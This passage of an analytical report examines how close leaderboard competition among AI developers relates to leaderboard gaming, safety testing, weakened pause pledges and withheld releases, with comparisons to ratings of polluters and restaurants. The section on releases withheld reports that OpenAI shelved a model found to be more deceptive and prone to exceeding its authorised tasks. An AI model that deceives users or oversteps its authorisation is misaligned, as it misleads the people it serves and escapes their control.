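| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

The gaps in months are approximate because each score is uncertain by several points and some of the models were older than others. Google's model had been out since February, for instance, so its age explains part of the gap.

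DeepSeek is far enough behind that a single good release would probably not put it first, but it does not look as outmatched as a golfer playing against Tiger Woods in his best years. On Arena, DeepSeek-V4-Pro should win about 40% of its votes against the leader. DeepSeek can also undercut the leader. Arena says the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91 points behind, offers "solid performance" at a hundredth of the price.

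Meta's record is hard to reconcile with the last-place claim. In March 2026 its best Arena score was 1,335, the lowest of the eight developers that Stanford HAI compared. Its results had been flat for a year, which the institute attributed to a slowdown in competitive releases. Eight months later Meta had a model at 1,512 and ranked second, behind Google. xAI and OpenAI, second and fourth in March, had dropped out of the top 15. Meta is unusually rich, so its recovery is weak evidence of how a small company in the same position would do. But it does show that a developer with a low rank may be between models rather than giving up.

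### Raising a rank without a better model

With leads this small, a developer can move up the leaderboard without building a better model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, plus 16 more from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs.

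Choosing the best of many versions raises a score partly through luck. If a developer enters several copies of the same model, each with a typical rating error of 5 points, the best of 10 will on average be rated about 8 points too high, and the best of 50 about 11 points too high. The gain is larger if the versions really differ. If their true ratings typically vary by 20 points, the best of 10 would be about 31 points above the average version.

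Singh and colleagues simulated this effect. In their summary of the results, 10 versions add about 100 points, but in their fuller discussion, 20 versions add about 50. More versions should add more, so the two figures cannot describe the same simulated models. Arena objected in its reply that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and found that this gain disappeared as new votes came in.

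The researchers also tried the method on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, a Canadian developer, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error, around 20 points each, overlapped, and the experiment is no evidence that Arena's ratings are less accurate than their stated margins suggest. But a developer that can keep the higher score gains four places from this noise.

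New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer tailoring a version to please Arena's voters, who will go on liking it. Arena considers such tailoring a benefit, since private testing helps developers find the version that people prefer. Singh and colleagues worry that the preferred version does well on Arena but not at much else.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, is the clearest case for the researchers' side. The version Meta entered reached second place on the leaderboard, according to the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which does not name the company. Meta released a different version for download. In a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the downloadable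 version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. Meta disputed criticism that it had tuned special variants for the leaderboard and might have trained on test questions.

Arena's November 2026 table gives an idea of how much the customised version had inflated Llama 4's ranking. GPT-4.5, which had topped the leaderboard in March 2025, had fallen to 96th place. The downloadable Llama 4 Maverick was 260th, below a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

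Data from Arena's visitors can also help developers. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 downloadable models together had received 29.7%. They also found that raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not carry over directly to human votes. The experiment still suggests that a model can learn the kind of question Arena's visitors ask.

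Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on the goodwill of the large developers. Arena denied favouring those developers. It said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and open to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

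A developer could also raise its score by weakening its safeguards. When Claude Fable 5 flagged a request as dangerous, customers using Anthropic's API got a refusal. An evaluator could then either retry the question on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or mark it as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, so those tasks didn't measure Fable 5's own ability. When first and second place are a point apart, a slightly more permissive filter could change which model ranks first.

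### What Arena has changed since

Arena has closed the loophole that Meta used. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

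Arena now treats scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which corrects for most of the luck in those scores. It also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to voters, when its official list of retired models had 47. LMArena's published ranking code gives extra weight to models with few contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also records corrections for voters' habits, including a preference for the answer on the left.

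Arena has not adopted the researchers' first recommendation, that every score should become permanent and public. Developers may still test several private versions, see the results and withdraw the ones they don't like. Arena still gives them the conversations from those tests. A company with the staff to build 20 variants therefore keeps an advantage over one that can build only two. The advantage is largest in tailoring a model to Arena's visitors, and new votes cannot correct for that tailoring.

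### What a place is worth

Many people say that a developer's leaderboard rank affects where money goes. Willison, for example, wrote that people use Arena's scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. Neither he nor TechCrunch estimates what a developer gains by moving from third place to second. Arena's revenue shows that developers will pay to have their models evaluated, but they might do so just to find faults.

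The largest market reaction to an AI release had more to do with cost than with rank. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, large American technology companies temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars of market value. R1 was close to the top of Arena, 5 points behind the best American model in February, but Stanford HAI attributes the fall to fears that cheaper training methods would upset the business models of DeepSeek's rivals. An equally good model that cost as much as the others might not have alarmed investors. They may have learned from leaderboards that R1 was good, but that effect can't be separated from the effect of the news about cost.

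Prices are some evidence against a strong effect, at least for Arena's text table. In November 2026, first-placed Gemini 4 Carbon cost $8 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while eighth-placed Claude Fable 5.2 cost $32. If buyers followed only Arena, Anthropic could hardly charge four times as much for a lower-ranked model. But some buyers may follow the benchmark indexes that Fable 5.2 led, or test models on their own work, and list prices do not show how much each company sold. Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more to users as the leading models become harder to tell apart. A top place would then be worth less as the race for it became closer.

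The ties make it possible to measure the value of rank properly, because when two models are a point apart, chance largely decides which one Arena lists first. A researcher with sales data could compare many such pairs, as Gill and colleagues compared tied students, and see whether the model listed first attracts more customers. The same comparison would work for job applications or new investment, where there is even less evidence.

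Developers' own behaviour is currently the best sign that they value a high place. Meta would have had little reason to enter a customised version of Llama 4 if it thought nobody paid attention to the rankings. But its 27 private tests could have been partly for collecting feedback, and a company can overestimate how much a high ranking will help its sales.

Developers may also time their releases in response to rivals. Singh and colleagues report that a Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and another Google model regained the lead on the 21st. On 4 March 2025, models from OpenAI and xAI both reached the top. Because a new model can't be built overnight, Singh and colleagues infer that the companies were testing several versions at once. Google may have held its second model back until it needed to respond to OpenAI, or it may have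 planned to release it that week anyway. Similarly, we can't tell from the dates of Google's four releases in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026 whether it released any of them early because of a rival's score.

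## What developers did with safety work while rivals were close

A developer can release a model sooner by shortening the safety tests before launch. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this. The company had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's summary of the story, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

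### Shorter tests and late documents

The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that GPT-4's testers had six months in 2023, while some testers in 2025 had less than a week, and one of them called the change "reckless" (retold in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). OpenAI had also reduced the resources for testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), so it was apparently not using a bigger team to do the same work faster.

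OpenAI had a large lead on Arena in early 2023, but it had lost that lead by March 2025, when it and xAI reached first place on the same day. Testing time fell as the lead disappeared, which is what the race models predict. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in the public record.

But much else changed in those two years. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, while many later releases were smaller, more frequent updates. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also moved towards automated tests backed up by deeper reviews. A week of automated testing on a modest update might find as much as a month of manual testing on a new kind of model. The link with competition comes from news reports, which said OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. When a journalist asked about the cuts, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety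 framework.

Time is an imperfect measure of care. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between its main safety evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the shorter interval had forced staff to test often when they would have preferred to test thoroughly. Less frequent testing may therefore be better, although a company in a hurry would also have a motive to believe this.

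The timing of safety tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI disclosed to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its flagship model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. A rush to launch publicly would not explain this, because OpenAI's staff were already using the model. None of the other eight developers in the institute's review disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI may look worse here only because it answered the question.

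Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the model card until about three weeks later. The model went straight to the top of Arena's leaderboard. Google told TechCrunch that it had regarded the release as experimental, and did not mention rivals. It may have completed its tests before the launch and published the results late, but outsiders could not check them during the weeks when the model was attracting the most attention.

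### What the competitor clauses allow

OpenAI published its competitor clause four days after the Financial Times story, in version 2 of its safety framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. High capability means that a model could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if all of the following happen:

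1. Another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms this.
3. It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It publicly acknowledges the change.
5. It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

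To illustrate this reasoning, suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with a weapon, and good safeguards on every capable model would stop 90 of them. If one rival has no safeguards and 80 of those 90 switch to its model, OpenAI's safeguards stop only 10, so weakening them would do little extra harm. But a second careful developer could reason the same way. If several developers have dropped their safeguards, each can truthfully say that restoring its own would achieve little, although restoring all of them would stop 90 people.

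OpenAI's clause depends on how careless a capable rival is. A careless developer ten months behind the leader could trigger it on reaching the danger threshold, while a careful rival one point behind could not. The clause is evidence that OpenAI considers its competitors when it plans, but it has little to do with how closely they rank.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This change did not depend on what rivals did.

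Google DeepMind's clause, which the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes beside the others, is looser. In the quoted passage, Google does not promise to confirm what rivals are doing, announce a change or stay safer than anyone else. It calls its safeguards recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google reasons that the measures protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. It made a similar point about security in its current framework, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

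Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had only a narrow exception for an extreme emergency. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026, it replaced this clause with promises that depend on rivals in a different way.

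| Safety framework | What rivals have to do | What the developer may or must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must announce it and stay safer than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, as quoted in 2025 | Fail to adopt similar measures | May decide not to adopt its own recommended measures |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation |
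| Anthropic, February 2026 | Be far behind, or all have strong safety measures | Must delay its own work if that is necessary to contain the risk or match them |
| Meta, April 2026 | Change "industry practices" | May re-evaluate its safeguards |

Meta's wording is the vaguest. The Future of Life Institute quotes it as allowing Meta to re-evaluate safeguards periodically, "including as frontier risks and industry practices evolve". That could mean copying a rival's improvements to safeguards or its cuts to them.

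### Anthropic's promise to wait if it is ahead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, contains the most explicit link between a developer's lead and its safety work. Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed, if it has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

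Anthropic's promise resembles the leader's decision in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. The promise is weakest when rivals are close. Anthropic did not define a "significant lead", and first place on the public indexes has often lasted only weeks. The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high, since the model must be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security.

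Anthropic also promises that if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that those models are safe, it will match their overall risk reduction and delay its own work until it can. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to copy it, but won't necessarily delay its work to do so.

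None of the three promises covers a close rival with weak safeguards, when the pressure to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Outsiders can rely on this freedom much less than on a commitment, because they cannot tell in advance when the company would use it. Anthropic still had an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026.

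Anthropic has named competition as a reason for the rewrite more openly than any other developer. Its policy describes a collective action problem in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. An executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

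But Anthropic was preparing for this situation, which it said in the policy "has not yet arisen". It was worried about rivals' safeguards as well as their speed, and it did not mention leaderboards.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that would apply even to a company with no close rival. It could not always tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Some of the planned protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

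### What critics answered

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth much. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Williams and Freund of GovAI were less hostile in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their view of the rewritten policy was initially rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts scrutiny, and possibly regulators, probably more than it would by admitting high risk in a published report and releasing the model anyway.

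Williams and Freund were less worried than some critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the 2024 clause had always given it a way out. The old policy also gave managers a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger very expensive protections or a halt. Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to leave in place a promise it would not keep.

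Their most important observation is that the new policy reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised strong future protections and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker promises and adds to them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards if the company knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it is unsure, which must be most of the time, the new policy favours less protection than the old one.

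Williams and Freund accepted that the collective action problem was real, but thought Anthropic was therefore obliged to push harder for regulation. They also pointed out that the rewrite kept existing safeguards and added to them. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself against them. If a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

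### Four weakened pledges

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, though these changes differed greatly in size.

In its earlier framework, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which two executives decide whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a release. The institute's reviewers considered this a retreat from its commitment to pause.

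OpenAI had added the competitor clause, but it kept its requirement for safeguards during development at the highest level of danger, and METR still counted it in December 2025 among the companies with conditions for halting development. The reviewers judged that Google had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Yet *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, called that update an improvement overall because it added an earlier level of warning and a higher security standard. It also criticised the framework's thin section on governance and reliance on the company's own judgment.

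The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than anything in the policies, although Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic could now publish a report calling the risk unacceptable and still go ahead. The changes in wording are public, so readers can check them whether or not they share the reviewers' views.

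The companies' positions on Arena do not fit the explanation that close scores caused the retreat. If close scores were the cause, only the companies with the closest rivals should have retreated.

| Developer | When the framework changed | Position on Arena around that time | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Had shared the top in March 2025 | A rival's unguarded model could raise the risk whatever OpenAI did |
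| Anthropic | February 2026 | First by 8 points in March 2026 | Competition, unclear thresholds, slow regulation |
| Meta | April 2026 | Last of eight in March 2026, 168 points behind | Protections should keep pace with more capable AI |
| Google DeepMind | By April 2026 | Third in March 2026, 9 points behind | Safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them |

Meta was far behind the leaders when it dropped its promise to halt development under certain conditions. But it was about to make a comeback with Muse Spark, and it published the new framework alongside that model's safety report. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the framework as "more rigorous" than the old one. A low ranking may be a poor guide to how close to the leaders a company expects to be a month later. xAI, which was second on Arena in March 2026, is also hard to fit into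 the pattern. METR did not list it among the developers with conditions for halting development, so it may have had no such pledge to weaken.

The dates suggest that the companies may have been reacting to each other's policies rather than each other's scores. Anthropic, Meta and Google all published new frameworks between 24 February and 17 April 2026. In the middle of that period, Williams and Freund warned that other companies might treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after a rival had made one.

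Regulation is another possible explanation. California's law requiring large developers to publish a framework had taken effect in January, and European enforcement was due in August. Several companies had to revise their documents that spring anyway, and lawyers generally dislike promises that a regulator could hold against their client.

METR found in December 2025 that eight developers had conditions for halting development. Four were the companies that the institute criticised. The others were Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which are less prominent in the race to build the best general-purpose model. If their documents show that these last four have kept their conditions, competition at the frontier becomes a more likely cause of the retreat. If they have weakened them too, politics or the new laws are more likely causes.

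### Safeguards added in a close race

The same developers also added costly protections while their rivals were close. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. These safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In July, OpenAI announced safeguards against biological misuse, and Google DeepMind and xAI followed in August.

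Four competitors took on similar burdens within about four months, when small leads decided first place. Anthropic said its framework had led it to build better classifiers, and that the burden had been reasonable. It also said the framework had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months of its announcement. It called this a race to the top, in which rivals compete to improve their safeguards.

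According to the blog post that collected the competitor clauses, Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their safeguards against misuse, Google had revealed almost nothing about how well its own worked, and xAI's claims were dubious. All four companies announced safeguards, but they did not necessarily invest equally in them.

Anthropic also relaxed a related rule shortly before it had to comply with it. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its new security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The blog suspected that the company could not have met the original version. Anthropic said the danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. Both explanations may be true. The launch of a single model therefore involved both a new protection and a loosened requirement.

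### Releases withheld

In early 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a Mythos model to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June.

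This is the strongest case of a developer giving something up for safety. Such attacks would probably have hurt strangers whose computers ran the flawed software, so few of Anthropic's customers would have paid extra for the restraint. Anthropic also temporarily gave up whatever place Mythos would have earned on the leaderboards.

Anthropic led Arena by only 8 points in March, but that lead was between publicly available models. If Mythos was far ahead of everything its rivals had, Anthropic could wait to release it, as a leader with a comfortable margin can in the race model. A company can also keep using a withheld model itself, including for research on the next one. And a public release that led to a wave of attacks would have been a disaster for Anthropic too.

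On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

Those faults would have annoyed customers as well as worried safety researchers, since customers don't want to pay for an assistant that misleads them or exceeds its instructions. Commercial sense and concern for safety would have led to the same decision. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Still, a company that cared only about its rank would have been tempted to release the earlier model and fix it later.

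Both developers were at or near the top when they held back. Anthropic led Arena in March, and OpenAI's existing GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index until November. Being in the lead may make it easier for a developer to be careful. It is equally possible that only leaders have models dangerous enough, or watched closely enough, for a withheld release to make the news. A struggling developer might cancel an unsafe model without telling anyone.

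### Talks between rivals

By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these statements came with many conditions. Well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and they had not settled what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

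One would expect those conditions from companies that fear losing a close race. The conditions also let a company support a pause in public at little risk, because it can be confident that they will not be met.

In September the talks became more direct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had acknowledged weeks of calls with one another about safety rules, according to the business newsletter The Business Index in *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Just Signalled Who Really Sets AI's Rules* (2026). This is thin evidence, and it does not show that any of them changed a release date or added a test. Based on the laboratory studies of rank, we would have expected less contact, since people near the top of a ranking were less willing to share information with someone ranked next to them. The companies may have a better reason to talk than those participants did, because all three could suffer if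 one of them caused a disaster. They could also gain by agreeing on rules before a government wrote stricter ones, or on rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

A shared minimum testing period would be more informative than an endorsement. If every company had to give outside testers at least four weeks, none could gain an advantage by giving them only one week, and outsiders could check whether each company had complied.

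### Why the record cannot show cause

It is hard to tell from the public record whether close rivals change safety work, because there are almost no periods without them for comparison. The main exception is early 2023, when OpenAI had a large lead, but no leading developer had yet published a safety framework. Since then, a rival has nearly always been within a few months of the leader. Developers cut tests, added classifiers, weakened pledges and withheld models under much the same conditions, so close rivals alone cannot explain why they did one rather than another.

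The effect of rank is even harder to isolate, because when a rival releases a better model, the developer loses a place on the leaderboard and may lose customers, investors and staff at the same time. Its managers would feel that pressure even if no leaderboard existed. None of the statements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google about competition quoted here mentions a ranking.

These statements are imperfect evidence. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise would rather blame its rivals than admit it no longer wants to pay, and a company that cut its tests to win a race has little reason to say so. The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because they depend on a leak, a published document or a company that wants credit.

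Developers could answer the question with records they probably already keep:

- the testing schedule that safety staff proposed before managers set a launch date, and the days they actually got
- requests for more time, with the replies
- the computing power and staff hours spent on safety each week
- launch discussions that mention a leaderboard, a rival's release or a particular customer
- weekly sales and lost contracts

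With the first of these, a researcher could compare launches in which a rival unexpectedly took the lead during testing with launches in which none did. Suppose safety staff asked for 30 days of testing each time and got an average of 21 when a rival took the lead and 28 when none did. If the two groups of models were otherwise similar, the seven-day difference would be an estimate of how much testing time is lost when a rival takes the lead. It would not yet separate the effect of losing rank from the effect of losing customers.

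Changes to how leaderboards calculate rankings could help separate the effect of rank from that of ordinary competition. When Artificial Analysis reweighted its index in June 2026, a developer could lose a place overnight although no model had improved and no price had changed. If managers shortened safety tests in the following days, before sales had time to react, the ranking would be the likely cause. Ordinary competition would be the better explanation if they shortened tests only when a rival released a better product. Near-ties on Arena allow the same comparison.

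Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. If developers published their safety spending each quarter, outsiders could check whether it fell after a rival took first place.

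## How companies in other industries responded to public ratings

Outsiders can see more of what companies do in some other industries than in AI. American factories have to report their toxic emissions, health inspectors visit restaurants, and laboratories crash-test new cars. Researchers can therefore check whether a company with a bad grade later improved. Most of their studies test the effect of a low grade, or of being graded at all, rather than of a close rival, so they provide more evidence about the last-place claim than about the proximity claim.

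### Polluters with poor ratings

KLD Research & Analytics rated American companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. It listed each company's environmental strengths, such as recycling, and concerns, such as hazardous waste. In 2001 KLD began rating all of the 1,000 largest companies in a broad stock index, and in 2003 it added the other 2,000 in the index. KLD chose which companies to add based on their size, so a company could not volunteer for a rating just as it was about to clean up.

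In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used this expansion to study several hundred companies. Those that received a poor rating tended to cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies did, according to the summary in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015). This is evidence against the last-place claim, although a poor rating is much more common than last place. In Sharkey and Bromley's sample, 29.5% of the rated companies had one in 2001.

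Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Some pollution is cheap to prevent. One electronics company reduced its lead emissions by changing its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals company had supervisors look for leaks every four hours.

Sharkey and Bromley's results are less clear about whether poor ratings prompt larger emissions cuts than better ones. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, comparing each company's emissions across years and using unrated companies as a baseline. Poorly rated companies cut their emissions more than unrated ones, but companies with neutral or better ratings seem to have cut theirs at least as much. Being rated may lead companies to cut emissions even when the rating isn't poor.

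The main aim of the study was to find out whether companies respond to their competitors' ratings. As KLD rated more of a company's competitors, that company's emissions changed as follows:

| Company's own rating | Less competitive industries | More competitive industries | Less regulated industries | More regulated industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear change | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
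| Neutral, mixed or good | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| None | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Fell |

Poorly rated companies responded only where they faced strong competition or heavy regulation. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that customers in a competitive industry can easily leave a company with a bad rating, especially if they can see its competitors' ratings.

The directions of the effects in the table are more trustworthy than their sizes, which are hard to believe. Taken literally, the estimates for competitive industries mean that each additional percentage point in the share of competitors that were rated cut a poorly rated company's emissions by almost a third, so ten points would nearly eliminate them. Only about 70 of the 854 yearly observations came from poorly rated companies, and because the study used a logarithmic scale, a few companies that stopped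 emitting altogether could have a huge influence on the estimates. Sharkey and Bromley also could not assign ratings at random.

The study also doesn't test the proximity claim. It measured how many of a company's competitors had ratings, and a company can have many rated competitors without having a rating close to any of theirs. It counted an industry as more competitive when sales were spread among many companies. Frontier AI might count as uncompetitive on that measure because a handful of developers dominate it, however close their scores are.

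A good rating may make a company complacent. Companies that KLD rated favourably in the early 1990s went on to perform worse, according to *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). If safety leaderboards worked the same way, the gap between developers would narrow partly because those at the bottom felt pressure to improve and partly because those at the top became less careful.

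KLD's praise was also less informative than its criticism. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that KLD's lists of concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, and that companies with more concerns polluted slightly more in later years. The lists of strengths did not accurately predict pollution.

### Grades in restaurant windows

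In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, starting in January 1998. An A required at least 90 points out of 100, a B at least 80 and a C at least 70. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing their score.

The economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that cards issued by inspectors raised inspection scores by 4.4 points where restaurants had to display them, and by about 3.3 points in cities where display was still voluntary. Every restaurant received a card from January 1998 onwards, so the estimates depend mainly on comparing scores before and after that date.

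Changes to the scoring rules made the comparison harder. A change in July 1997 raised scores by about 8 points, nearly twice as much as the cards did, presumably without improving kitchen cleanliness. Jin and Leslie could account for it because it came six months before the cards. A smaller change came only two months after the cards, so its effect is harder to separate from theirs.

The evidence on revenue is stronger, because inspectors visited at random times and restaurants still waiting for a card served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Compulsory display raised the revenue of a restaurant with an A by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. A restaurant with a B gained about 0.7%, and one with a C lost about 1%.

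Owners therefore had a good reason to want an A, whatever their neighbours scored. A restaurant with 89 points needed only one more to get an A, and points above 90 brought no further benefit. Any number of restaurants could earn an A, so those at the bottom did not have to overtake anyone. Later in 1998, an owner who had fixed a problem could also pay $161 for another inspection, up to once a year.

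Many low-scoring restaurants seem to have caught up. By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants scored above 90, and scores were much less spread out than in 1996, though the new scoring rules explain part of this. Closures do not seem to explain the effect of the cards, since leaving out restaurants that had probably closed barely changed it.

Jin and Leslie showed that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%, and argued that inspectors had therefore not just become more generous once a low score could cost a restaurant money. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

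The finding does not hold up well. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks shortly before the grade cards were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

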